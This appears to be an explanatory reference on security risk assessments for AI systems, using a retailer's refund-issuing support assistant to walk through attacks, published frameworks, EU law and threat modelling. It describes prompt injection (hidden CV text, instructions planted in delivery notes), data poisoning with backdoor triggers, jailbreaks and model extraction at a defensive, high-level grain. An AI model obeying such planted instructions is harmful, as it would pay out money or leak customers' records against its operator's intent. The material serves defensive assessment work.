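# Security risk assessments for AI systems, from design to monitoring

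## What a security assessment of an AI system protects

A security risk assessment of an AI system is a structured examination of how someone could attack the system, what harm the attack would do and which protections guard against it. Assessors usually work from a framework, a published set of principles, questions or controls. A control is any measure that makes an attack less likely or less harmful, such as an access limit or a backup. Governments, standards bodies and companies all publish frameworks, and most cover the system from initial design to shutdown.

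Suppose a retailer buys a language model from an outside company, fine-tunes it (trains it further) on its old support tickets and puts it on its website as a support assistant. The assistant can read customers' order records and issue refunds. The retailer is both a developer, because it adapts the model, and a system operator, because it runs the model in its own service.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

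Security specialists classify harm by the property that an attack damages. *Title 44* of the US Code (2011) defines the usual three. Confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure", integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and availability means timely and reliable access to it. *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), applies the same idea to AI systems, which should function as intended, be available when needed and not reveal sensitive data to unauthorised parties.

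Integrity needs a slightly broader definition for AI. An order database has integrity if nobody has altered its entries without permission. The assistant's model file could be just as unaltered, and the assistant could still refund a stranger who worded the request cleverly. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, therefore defines an integrity violation as an attacker forcing the system to perform against its intended objectives and produce output that suits the attacker. NIST also puts most leaks under "privacy", because researchers in this field use that word for secrets about both the model and the people in its training data, while a security engineer would call both "confidentiality".

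The table applies the three properties to the parts of the retailer's system. Each cell gives one way to lose the property.

| Asset | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data (the old tickets) | Customers' addresses and complaints leak | Somebody plants false tickets, and the model learns from them | The retailer loses the tickets and cannot retrain |
| Weights (the numbers that training sets and that fix the model's behaviour) | A thief copies the file | A supplier or intruder alters the model before it goes live | An intruder deletes the file, and no clean copy exists |
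| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) | A customer gets the assistant to recite its refund rules | An insider raises the refund limit | A faulty edit stops the assistant from answering |
| Retrieval store (records the system looks up as it answers) | One customer reads another's orders | A planted record supplies a false delivery date | The lookup fails, and order questions go unanswered |
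| Tools (here, the refund function) | An attacker uses a tool to send data out of the company | Money goes to the wrong person | A malicious instruction blocks legitimate refunds |
| Logs | Stored conversations expose personal details | An intruder erases the traces of an attack | Investigators find no record of the day in question |

Organisations tend to forget the less obvious assets. NCSC and CISA tell providers to treat logs as sensitive data and protect their confidentiality, integrity and availability. Their list of assets also includes user feedback, documentation and past assessments, since a report on a model's failure modes would help an attacker. System prompts leak more easily than their writers may expect. NIST cites an experiment in which a small, fixed set of queries extracted more than 60% of the prompts for some combinations of model and dataset.

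### The main attacks

Data poisoning means planting malicious examples in training data so that the model misbehaves. It damages integrity when the attacker wants to cause a specific wrong behaviour. A common form is a backdoor, where the model acts normally until an input contains a trigger word or pattern. Poisoning damages availability when the planted data make the model useless to everyone. An attacker can also tamper with a model directly and offer it to buyers. NIST cites research in which backdoors persisted after the buyer fine-tuned the model, so the retailer could not rely on fine-tuning with clean tickets to remove a backdoor from a model it bought.

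In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a trained model so that the model misclassifies it, which is a loss of integrity. The change is often too small for people to notice. Spam filters were among the first targets. Researchers have also fooled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers.

Model extraction, which copies a model's behaviour by querying it many times, damages confidentiality. The copy is often a step towards further attacks, because an attacker who knows a model's internals can prepare much stronger ones. Weight theft also damages confidentiality, but it is cruder. Someone gets into the system where the weights are stored and takes the file.

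Model inversion and membership inference also breach confidentiality, by exposing training data. In model inversion, an attacker uses the model's outputs to work out what the data contained. In membership inference, the attacker learns only whether a given record was in the data, but this can reveal a person's diagnosis if the data come from a study of patients with a rare disease. A common method of membership inference relies on the fact that training lowers the model's loss, a measure of its error, on the examples it learns from. The attacker measures the loss on the record and guesses that it was in the training set if the loss is below a threshold, such as the average loss on training examples.

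Prompt injection means getting a model to follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type them to the model (direct injection) or hide them in content that the model will read later (indirect injection). *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's NCSC, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. A customer of the retailer could try the same in an order's delivery notes. The instructions might tell the model to forward private records, pay a refund or stop using a tool, so prompt injection can damage any of the three properties.

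Resource exhaustion damages availability. The attacker sends inputs that take far more computation than normal ones, which slows the service for other users. NIST calls these "energy-latency attacks" and notes that they require only the ability to query the model. A short injected instruction that gives the model a long, looping task can have a similar effect.

Some attacks on generative models don't fit neatly under confidentiality, integrity or availability. A user who gets the retailer's assistant to write a phishing email has not stolen data or slowed the service. This could count as an integrity violation, since the assistant is doing something its operator forbade, but NIST puts it in a separate category, misuse enablement, which covers jailbreaks (prompts that get round the restrictions on a model's output).

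### Why ordinary software checks miss some of this

Much of an AI system is ordinary software, and ordinary security checks work on that part. Good password practice protects a file of model weights just as it protects a payroll file. Microsoft based its 2021 framework on the view that existing security practices remain relevant but need adapting. It warned that relying too heavily on academic research into attacks on models oversimplifies the problem in practice. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Launch of Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) also warns that hardening only the model is not enough. Ordinary checks still leave gaps, which have identifiable causes.

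One cause is that a model's behaviour comes from data. A programmer reviewing a conventional refund system can look for the line of code that lets the wrong person through, but the assistant's weights contain no such line. A reviewer could read all the surrounding software and miss a backdoor left in the model by poisoned tickets, and a tester would find it only by happening to try the trigger. Filtering the data before training helps, though NIST warns that finding poisoned examples in a large collection may be very difficult. Cryptographers can prove some algorithms secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for the widely used machine learning algorithms. Developers adopt most defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may break them.

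Another cause is that a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Databases have a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text so that the database engine can never interpret the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the system prompt, the customer's message and the retrieved order record as one run of text, from which it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word).

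NIST describes the flaw as similar to the one behind SQL injection. David C agrees that the two look alike but thinks the comparison is dangerous, because it leads experienced engineers to expect an equivalent fix, and there may never be one. David C advises treating the model as "inherently confusable" and limiting what it can do when an attacker succeeds. This second view is more useful to an assessor. If the retailer's engineers confirm that every database query is parameterised, the assessor can more or less rule out SQL injection. Filtering incoming messages for malicious prompts reduces the risk, but the assessor still can't rule out a successful attack.

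A test result describes the model that was tested, and retraining produces a different one. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot named Tay on Twitter and let it update in real time from its conversations. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to shift Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious messages would pass. Others submitted slightly varied samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware classification service, and caused it to misclassify that family. NIST points out that all these attacks took place after release and relied on continuous updating. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, states that developers should treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again. The retailer faces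 this problem even if it never retrains a model, because its supplier may replace the model behind the assistant.

### The phases of a system's life

The frameworks do not all divide a system's life into the same phases. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) acknowledges that international frameworks have no consistent view of the lifecycle. NCSC and CISA use four phases, while the UK government, Singapore and ETSI add a fifth for the end of the system's life. The differences are mostly in the labels. In these documents, "development" includes the phase called "training" in this report, and "maintenance" or "operation" includes monitoring.

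In the design phase, the retailer decides whether a language model suits the job and which data and tools it needs. It also draws up a threat model, which describes who might attack the system, how and why. In the training phase, the retailer chooses a supplier, collects tickets and fine-tunes the model. At deployment, it connects the model to order records and refunds, sets access limits and tests the whole system. In the monitoring phase, which lasts as long as the assistant is in service, staff keep logs, look for odd behaviour, install updates and respond to incidents. At retirement, the retailer securely disposes of the data, the model and its configuration, since a forgotten copy of the tickets can leak years later.

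The main reason to cover every phase is that an attack can enter in one and cause harm in another. A false ticket added during training may not harm the retailer until a customer types the trigger months later. The monitoring staff would then see strange refunds, but they could trace the cause only if someone had recorded during training where the tickets came from.

### Who does the assessing

In a self-assessment, an organisation answers the questions about its own system. Microsoft designed its framework for this use, so that a company can gather information on the current state of its AI security, find the gaps and track its progress. The people answering know the system well, but they are also judging their own work. In an independent assessment, someone from outside the team or organisation tests the system or inspects the evidence. ETSI's European standard requires security testing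 before release ("shall") but only recommends using independent testers ("should"), so a company can conform to the standard without an outside tester.

A certificate is a formal statement, from a body that checks conformity, that a product or organisation met a named standard when the body examined it. It covers only what the standard requires and only what the examiners looked at. A certificate for the retailer's office network, for example, would provide no evidence about its assistant. An organisation can follow a standard without a certificate. ETSI has a separate specification for evaluating an AI system against the ETSI requirements, which a company could use to check itself.

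### A short history

Microsoft released its framework in December 2021, covering the system from data collection to deployment. In November 2023, NCSC and CISA published their guidelines jointly with agencies from more than a dozen other countries. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore drew on those guidelines for its own, which it published in October 2024 with a companion guide of practical measures. The UK government also built on the 2023 guidelines for its voluntary code, published in January 2025, which it intended from the start as the basis for an international standard. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted the European standard on 8 December 2025. Because the later documents build on earlier ones, their broad agreement is weaker evidence that they cover the right questions than agreement among independent groups would be.

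## How the main frameworks are built and how to choose one

The frameworks share much of their content but are meant for different readers, so their entries look quite different. Microsoft wrote for security teams that already run a programme and want to extend it to AI. ETSI wrote requirements that one company can hold another to. Singapore's agency wrote for staff who want practical examples, and NIST is writing for organisations that already use its general catalogue of security controls.

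### Microsoft's controls

Microsoft surveyed 28 businesses and found that 25 lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. It adapted ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, instead of creating an entirely new framework, because many companies already followed the standard. The adapted framework covers eight areas: written security policies, data collection, data processing, training, deployment, monitoring, incident management and business continuity. None of them covers the decision to build a system or how to retire it.

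An entry combines an objective, a threat statement, a control and guidance. In the entry on data sources, the objective is to protect the integrity of the model's training data. The threat statement describes a company that collects data from untrusted sources. That data might contain sensitive personal information, make the model perform worse or break compliance rules. The control is to collect from trusted sources, keep a list of them, and have management approve and document any exception. Under the guidance, staff should store a record of the source with the data and give each collection an owner. If they want to train on inputs that a running model has received, they should treat those inputs as new data instead of simply trusting them.

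This entry is useful to the retailer because customers wrote most of the text in its old support tickets. A team that thinks of the tickets as "our own data" might never ask whether someone could have planted a false one.

The threat statement is less helpful. It mostly describes a company that has not applied the control, and it leaves out who would attack, how and why. It also includes a leak of personal data, which would be a loss of confidentiality, although the objective concerns integrity. An assessor who uses Microsoft's entries therefore still needs a separate threat model.

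Microsoft treats its guidance as optional. It suggests that organisations rate each control by severity, write down any guidance they can't follow, and repeat the assessment once or twice a year. It also warns that an organisation with no security programme should not start with this guidance.

Microsoft's framework is still available, but parts of it are out of date. It adapts the 2013 edition of ISO 27001, whereas ETSI's standard refers to the 2022 edition. Its table of attack types lists extraction, evasion, inference, inversion and poisoning but not prompt injection, which is a serious gap for anyone running a language model.

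### ETSI's provisions

ETSI divides its European standard into 13 principles, which contain 72 numbered provisions. Each principle is a broad aim, such as "Secure the supply chain", and for nearly all of them ETSI names the roles they mainly apply to. Besides developers and system operators, ETSI defines data custodians, who control data permissions and look after the data's integrity. It also defines end-users, who include employees and consumers, and gives the other roles duties to inform and protect them.

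Provision 5.2.3-2, for example, the second under the supply-chain principle, applies to a system operator that chooses a poorly documented or poorly secured model or component. The operator "shall" be able to justify the choice in writing, for instance by showing that no other supplier existed. Sub-provision 5.2.3-2.1 adds a risk assessment and mitigating controls, and 5.2.3-2.2 requires the operator to share the documentation with end-users. If the retailer's supplier revealed almost nothing about how it built the model, the retailer would have to explain to its customers, who are the end-users, why it bought the model.

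Unlike Microsoft, ETSI gives no separate threat statement and few examples. The examples are in a companion guide and include a company's customer chatbot, a hospital's chatbot for health advice and appointments, and a fraud detection system, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026). The customer chatbot is similar to the retailer's assistant.

Of ETSI's 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one requirement, marked by "shall", and the other 23 only recommend. ETSI requires system operators to log the actions of the system and its users but only recommends that they analyse the logs, so a company could conform without anyone reading them.

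ETSI puts four principles under design, five under development, one under deployment, two under maintenance and one under end of life. The deployment principle covers what operators tell users about the use of their data, the system's limitations and security updates, and how operators and developers support users after an incident. In a note, ETSI also reminds readers to consider testing before deployment, but it places the testing provisions in the development phase, along with those on access control and on plans for incidents and recovery.

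The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore puts secure infrastructure, incident management and red-teaming (testing by people who play the attacker) under deployment, where most launch teams would look for them. If the retailer gave each team only the ETSI phase that matched its job title, the people launching the assistant would receive provisions about customer notices. The retailer would do better to assign each provision to a named person.

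The standard is in force as a European standard. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standards.

### The guidelines from Singapore, the UK and the US

Singapore's companion guide turns the principles in the agency's guidelines into tables, with rows for each stage of a system's life. Each row gives a control, the threat it addresses, the party responsible and an example of how to implement it. In an invented row for the retailer, the control might be a refund limit, the threat might be prompt injection and the responsible party might be the payments team. The example might be a rule that a member of staff approves any refund above £50.

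This format shows what each control is for and what it looks like in practice, which ETSI's provisions often leave unclear. Its weakness is that teams can treat an example as the full requirement. A busy team may copy the £50 rule without asking whether an attacker could request a hundred refunds of £49.

The guidelines and the companion guide remain in use, and CSA's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) extends them to agents, meaning AI systems that act through tools. The agency published this addendum in June 2026, after consulting the public on a draft from October to December 2025. The addendum explains how to map an agent's workflow step by step and look for points where an attacker could exploit it. It then lists controls for each phase and applies them to worked cases, including coding assistants, automated client onboarding and fraud detection. It doesn't repeat the basic measures in the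 2024 documents, so organisations should read them together.

The 2023 guidelines from NCSC and CISA are the least formal of the group. Each entry is a short instruction, such as "Identify, track and protect your assets", followed by a few paragraphs of advice. The entries are hard to audit because they have no verbs that separate requirements from recommendations and no column for a responsible party. Much of the advice reappears in ETSI's standard, whose fifth principle, "Identify, track and protect the assets", nearly copies the original heading. A company that already works to the ETSI standard will probably find little new in the 2023 text, but it is easy to read and still a good introduction for managers.

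Shadow AI Watch (2026) reported that six national cybersecurity agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK also published joint guidance on AI agents, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, on 1 May 2026.

### NIST's overlays

NIST maintains SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security and privacy controls that US federal agencies must use and many other organisations have adopted. The catalogue covers information systems of every kind, so much of it is not specific to AI. An overlay adapts it to one type of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes creating an overlay as selecting controls from the catalogue, modifying them where necessary, adding guidance and filling in values that the catalogue leaves open.

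NIST (2026) showed what the entries might look like in an annotated outline for predictive AI, which covers systems that forecast or classify. Each entry has these parts:

- the control's number and name
- whether NIST's "moderate" baseline already includes the control (a baseline is a ready-made selection from the catalogue, here for systems whose failure would cause serious but not catastrophic harm)
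- the phases in which it applies
- the assumptions behind it
- the tailoring, meaning whatever the overlay changes or adds for AI
- the codes of the relevant attacks in NIST's taxonomy

The entry for AC-06, Least Privilege, is typical. The control is an old rule that people and programs should have only the access they need. It is in the moderate baseline, it applies continuously, and NIST assumes that the organisation may already manage access centrally. The tailoring extends the rule to models, training pipelines and AI agents. It suggests giving each pipeline or service its own identity instead of a shared account, and restricting that identity to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. Here, the retailer's engineers would give the assistant a separate account from the website, because the website can probably do things that the assistant should not.

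The outline fills in 11 such entries, five for controls in the moderate baseline and six for controls added to it. NIST keeps the wording of each control and adds explanation to all 11. For vulnerability scanning, it also specifies that scans take place at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation sets according to risk.

An overlay is therefore efficient for an organisation that has already implemented the baseline, but close to useless on its own. NIST assumes that the organisation already has a risk management process, a cybersecurity programme and the full moderate baseline. An overlay may include an enhancement to a control but omit the control itself, because NIST assumes the underlying IT system already has it. NIST has asked for comments on whether it is right to assume the moderate baseline.

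The project has not yet gone beyond a concept paper and this outline. NIST first planned to issue a public draft early in the US fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it set a new target of April to June 2026 for the overview and the predictive AI volume. The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed only the August 2025 concept paper and the January 2026 outline after its update of 20 October 2026. That update renamed the project because, under an executive order of 29 September, federal departments must replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST did not change its earlier documents, so both names are in use.

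NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. The retailer would need the volumes on generative AI and agents, which come after the volume on predictive AI in the planned order.

### What ETSI's standard covers least

ETSI's standard is the easiest of these documents to analyse by security property (confidentiality, integrity and availability) because its provisions are numbered and final. ETSI does not sort the provisions this way, so the table's classification is this reference's own. The table lists a provision under a property if its wording deals mainly with harm to that property, and under general governance otherwise. Most of the general governance provisions concern training, documentation, testing or communication, but a few are technical measures, such as access control, that protect all three properties.

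| Phase | Principles | Provisions | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | General governance | Provisions with a "shall" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 4 | 26 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 23 | 18 |
| Development | 5 | 31 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 17 | 22 |
| Deployment | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Maintenance | 2 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| End of life | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 72 | 7 | 11 | 3 | 51 | 49 |

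Availability gets the least attention, with three provisions. System operators shall adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI, and they should be able to restore a known good state. Developers and operators shall create, test and maintain incident management and recovery plans. All three provisions concern what happens after an attack has succeeded. No provision mentions denial of service or the exhaustion of computing resources. ETSI suggests limiting how often outsiders can query a model, a common defence against exhaustion, but the reasons it gives are reverse engineering and poisoning.

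Some of the sorting is debatable. One provision requires systems to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. It counts as integrity here because ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to cause errors or unintended outcomes, but the part about failure belongs to availability. Moving this provision and the one on query limits to availability would raise the availability total to five, still below the seven for confidentiality.

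A count of provisions is also a crude measure of emphasis, because building a system that withstands attack takes far more work than sending staff a security newsletter, yet each counts as one provision. Many of the general provisions also help availability, since a good threat model would include an attacker who wants to take the service down. But a team that only works down the list will rarely have to ask what happens if the assistant stops working. The retailer should add its own questions, such as how much computation one customer can use and who answers customers during an outage.

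Other frameworks can fill part of the gap. Microsoft has a separate area for business continuity, which includes degraded service. NIST's outline adds a control for detecting denial of service that the moderate baseline lacks. Its entry also covers systems that overload themselves by updating their models in an uncontrolled loop.

### The EU's legal duty

These frameworks are voluntary for most private companies unless a customer writes one into a contract. By contrast, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity and to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance.

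The Act classifies a system as high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment and credit scoring. Annex I lists EU product laws, and an AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product those laws cover. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duty for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for Annex I systems to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers postponed it because the supporting standards and the national authorities were not ready. A system on the market before its date falls under the duty only if its design later changes significantly, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

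Article 15 probably does not apply to the retailer's support assistant, because Annex III does not list customer service. If the retailer used the same model to screen job applicants, that second system would probably be high-risk.

Companies that do fall under the Act will want to know whether following ETSI's standard satisfies Article 15. When a company follows a harmonised standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. ETSI's standard does not appear to carry this "presumption of conformity". ETSI claims only that the standard is aligned with the Act and positioned to support its cybersecurity provisions. It also notes that experts in a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two other European standards bodies, are responsible for the standards that will underpin the Act.

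Judging by its text, ETSI's standard does not appear to be a harmonised standard under the AI Act. A harmonised standard normally refers to a request from the European Commission and has an annex that links its clauses to the law. ETSI's standard has neither, and it lists the AI Act only as background reading. A company can offer conformity with the standard as evidence of good practice, but shouldn't rely on it as proof of legal compliance.

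The 2026 amendment confirms one shortcut through the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of products with digital elements. A high-risk AI system that falls under that law and meets its conditions is deemed to comply with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, but only as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers those requirements.

### Choosing a framework

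The choice of framework depends partly on the security measures an organisation already has. Microsoft and NIST both assume a working security programme, so a company without one should fix its passwords, backups and software updates before it takes on the extra work of an AI framework. Beyond that, the choice depends mainly on the organisation's role.

A developer should probably start with the ETSI standard. It sets specific duties for developers, such as publishing cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints that reveal whether anyone has altered a file) so that customers can check they received the real model. It is also the framework European customers are most likely to ask about. Microsoft's entries cover the daily handling of data in more detail. They call for verifying datasets by hash before use, keeping versions, and being able to trace every model to its training data. A developer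 that already has an ISO 27001 programme can add these controls with little reorganisation.

The Singapore documents are practical for system operators. The agency addresses them to system owners, and a row that names a responsible party and gives an example is easier to act on than a bare requirement. They are less useful as proof to others, because they contain no fixed set of requirements that an operator can show it has met. An operator that needs such proof can use ETSI's provisions as the checklist and Singapore's examples as the instructions. ETSI has mapped its requirements to Singapore's guidelines, which should save some duplicated work.

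A buyer of a hosted service can't inspect the training data or the supplier's servers, so it depends on what the supplier agrees to reveal. ETSI's provisions are the most useful here because a buyer can copy them into a contract, but some are only recommendations. Developers "shall" notify operators of security updates, but they only "should" pass on their documentation, share their test findings and help operators evaluate changes to the model, for example through preview access. A supplier could conform to the standard and still withhold most of what the buyer needs for its own assessment. ETSI also requires the buyer to carry out due diligence on an external provider but only recommends making sure that the provider follows the standard. A careful buyer would write these recommendations into the contract as obligations.

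The general frameworks don't cover agents in enough detail for an organisation that uses them. ETSI requires that an AI system has only the permissions it needs on other systems, and that someone assesses the risk of granting them, but none of its provisions covers an agent's sequence of actions. Singapore's addendum does, and its final version is already available. The guidance from the six agencies is another option, and NIST's overlay for agents may become one after 2026. An organisation that already uses SP 800-53 should still follow the NIST project, since the overlays will fit its existing records. In the meantime, it can apply NIST's method itself by noting which of its existing controls address each attack in the taxonomy.

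The retailer fits all of these descriptions because it fine-tunes a model bought from a supplier and runs it as an agent. It could sensibly use ETSI's standard as the main list, Singapore's addendum for the refund function, and a few extra questions about availability.

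## Setting the scope and rating the risks at the design stage

Before the retailer uses a checklist, it has to decide what it is assessing and which risks to focus on. It should do this during design, when it can still remove the assistant's power to issue refunds without rewriting the system. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore sets out four steps in its 2024 companion guide. An organisation first assesses the security risks to its AI system. It then decides which to address first, based on their possible impact and its resources, and chooses and carries out protective measures. Finally, it assesses the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with those measures in place, and either reduces it further or accepts it.

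Most of the work is in the first step. No Starch Press' *Practical AI Security* gives the usual order for threat modelling: define the system's boundaries, identify the assets, map the data flows and then list the threats. With the decisions that Singapore's steps call for, the retailer has seven tasks. It lists the assets, assigns roles, draws the data flows, models the threats, rates the risks, chooses controls and has a named person accept the residual risk. The order matters because each task uses the results of earlier ones. For instance, the retailer can't judge whether an outsider can reach the refund function until it has drawn the data flows that lead there.

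### Assets, boundaries and owners

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends starting with assets instead of attacks. Its list includes users' trust in the system's answers and the integrity of an agent's actions, which no equipment inventory would show and which Microsoft thinks teams often under-protect. The retailer's machine learning team would probably list the weights, the tickets and the system prompt, but it might leave out the money that the refund function can pay out, because that is in another department's budget.

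One way to find assets the assessment has missed is to ask every affected department what it would lose if the assistant published everything it can read, did the worst thing its tools allow, or stopped working on the busiest day of the year. These questions cover confidentiality, integrity and availability in plainer words. The payments team will mention fraud, and customer service will point out that its staff would have to answer the phones during an outage.

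Microsoft also wants teams to ask which actions the system should never take. The retailer might decide that the assistant must never send a refund anywhere except to the card used for the purchase, and must never show a customer somebody else's order. Engineers can test rules like these more easily than an aim such as "protect customer data".

A good scope for the retailer's system would run from the customer's browser to the payment provider and include the ticket archive, the logs, the model's supplier and any staff who approve refunds. A common mistake is to limit the scope to the language model. An assessor may then spend two weeks trying to make the model produce forbidden content and never open the code that pays refunds. Microsoft reports, without giving figures, that many teams see AI systems fail more often in the gaps between components than at their most obvious boundaries, and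 the retailer's system has many such gaps. If the retailer leaves something out, such as the card payment system, it should write down which other assessment covers it.

Each asset then needs one owner, who should be a person rather than a team so that a specific individual can explain why a control is missing. The head of payments might own the refund function, the customer service manager the tickets, and a named engineer the system prompt. In the AI risk analysis procedure from OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes security guidance), organisations assign responsibility only after they have decided how to treat the risks. The retailer needs owners early because they know how their parts of the system work, and it needs to revisit the list later because every new control adds work that someone must be responsible for.

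### Data flows and taint tracing

A data-flow diagram shows where information enters a system, which components handle it and where it ends up. Microsoft warns teams to draw the system as it operates, not the simplified version in the design documents. For an AI system, the diagram should cover how the software assembles each prompt, which outside sources it draws on, which tools the model can call, and where a person has to give approval.

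Taint tracing means following untrusted data through such a diagram. CSA, the Singapore agency, uses it in its addendum on agents, along with a scale of autonomy levels. Both come from NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*, which presents them as a way to assess and reduce an agent's exposure to prompt injection.

The assessor begins by marking every input that an outsider can influence as tainted. Whatever the system produces from a tainted input is tainted too, and this includes a model's output, because an instruction anywhere in the input can affect all of it. The taint ends only at a check that the attacker's wording can't sway. The assessor then looks for places where tainted data reaches a tool that could do harm. For the retailer, the trace of a refund might look like this:

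| Step | Who can influence the data | Tainted? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer logs in, and the website passes on the account number | Only the website's own code | No |
| The customer types a message | The customer | Yes |
| The assistant picks an order to look up | The customer, through the message | Yes |
| The order record arrives, including the delivery notes | Whoever wrote the notes | Yes |
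| The assistant requests a refund | The customer and whoever wrote the notes | Yes |
| The refund function pays | The same people, unless ordinary code checks the request | Depends on the check |

The delivery notes are the easiest entry to get wrong, since the record comes from the retailer's own database and looks trustworthy. The trace also shows that the two dangerous steps need different treatment. When the assistant picks an order, it is enough for ordinary code to compare the order's account number with the untainted one from the login and refuse if they differ. When the assistant requests a refund, code can confirm that the order belongs to the customer and that the amount is no more than the customer paid, but it can't confirm that the vase arrived broken. Some taint remains, so the retailer needs a spending limit or staff review at that step. A filter that searches messages for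 malicious instructions would not remove the taint at either step, because an attacker can reword the message until it passes.

The retailer would do better to trace its training data separately. Customers also wrote the old tickets used for fine-tuning, so strictly speaking, the fine-tuned weights and everything the assistant produces may be tainted, and a diagram that marks everything as tainted doesn't help anyone decide where to put a check.

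How well tracing works depends on how freely the agent can act, which is the reason for the autonomy levels:

- At Level 0, one request leads to one call to a model.
- At Level 1, a request sets off several calls in an order that the programmers fixed in advance.
- At Level 2, the programmers fix the decision points, but the model chooses which branch to take.
- At Level 3, the model decides which tools to call and when, and it can repeat steps or change its plan.

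An engineer can trace a Level 1 system by hand because it has only one path. At Level 2, the number of paths is finite but grows quickly. Three yes-or-no choices give up to 8 paths, and ten give up to 1,024. A Level 3 agent can loop, so nobody can list all its paths. The assessor has to assume that once tainted data enters, it can reach every tool the agent has.

The retailer's assistant is at Level 2 if it only chooses whether to look up an order, refund it or hand the customer over to a person. If the engineers later let it keep trying tools until the customer seems satisfied, it would be at Level 3, and the old diagram would no longer cover what it can do. The level measures how hard an agent is to trace, not how much harm it can cause. A Level 1 script that pays every invoice it receives can do more harm than a Level 3 agent that searches a public catalogue.

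CSA works through cases at different levels of autonomy, including an automated system for taking on new clients. The applicant supplies the documents, so the taint starts with the first upload and passes to the names and figures that the system extracts, then to the decision to open an account. The assessor has to find out whether the data is checked before the account is opened, for example against an official register or by a member of staff.

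### From attack names to threats

The retailer now knows what it could lose and how, and a threat model adds who might cause the loss. Microsoft suggests asking who the adversary is, what they want and how the system could help them, intentionally or not. The retailer's adversaries might include customers who want refunds for goods they kept, criminals who want addresses in bulk, and a former employee with a grudge. Microsoft also includes accidents, such as users treating a model's guess as expert judgement. If the assistant refunds the wrong order because a customer described it badly, the retailer loses as much money as it would if an attacker had tricked the assistant.

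A useful entry describes a threat by naming the attacker, route, asset and result, rather than just naming an attack such as "prompt injection". For example, an entry might read, "A customer writes instructions in the delivery notes, the assistant reads them while looking up the order, and it refunds goods that arrived intact." An engineer who reads this can see at least two places to intervene.

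Teams short of time often copy a published list of attacks instead, but the list can be out of date. A retailer that copied Microsoft's 2021 table would miss prompt injection, the most obvious way to attack a support assistant. Published lists are more useful as a second step, because they contain attacks that a payments team is unlikely to think of, such as membership inference. For each entry, the retailer can write down either how the attack would work on its own system or why it couldn't, since an entry with neither was probably just copied.

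### Microsoft's severity levels

Microsoft suggests five severity levels in its 2021 framework. A system is rated critical if it handles sensitive personal data or data covered by legal or industry rules, if its compromise would greatly damage the business, if it could cause injury or death, or if it supports infrastructure such as power or water. It is rated high if it handles sensitive or confidential data or if its compromise would cause large but contained damage. The medium level includes systems in noncritical business use. The low and informational levels are mostly for models that are not in live use.

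Sensitive personal data appears under both the critical and high levels, so two careful assessors could rate the retailer's assistant differently. Microsoft adds that severity is probably lower for an off-the-shelf model with no other input, but this doesn't apply to the retailer's assistant because it reads order records. The levels describe a whole system, so a company can use them to decide which of its ten AI systems to assess first, but not to rank the threats to one of them.

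For that, Microsoft offers a starting table that rates five types of attack by likelihood, impact and exploitability. Likelihood and exploitability get the same rating for every attack, so they share a column here, and the attacks with the highest impact come first:

| Attack | Impact | Likelihood and exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | High | Low |
| Inversion | High | Medium |
| Inference | Medium | Medium |
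| Evasion | Medium | High |
| Extraction | Low | High |

Microsoft bases likelihood on how available the model and the attack techniques are to attackers. This is close to what "exploitability" normally means, so the separate rating for exploitability adds nothing to the ranking. Microsoft intends the table only as an example and advises each organisation to fill in its own version with security architects, machine learning engineers and red-team members. The retailer would change several ratings. For example, extraction has a low impact on a company that bought its model but a high impact on the company that sold it.

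### RAND's ranking of controls

*AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), from the US research organisation RAND, ranks controls as well as attacks. It comes with a tool that recommends controls according to the user's answers.

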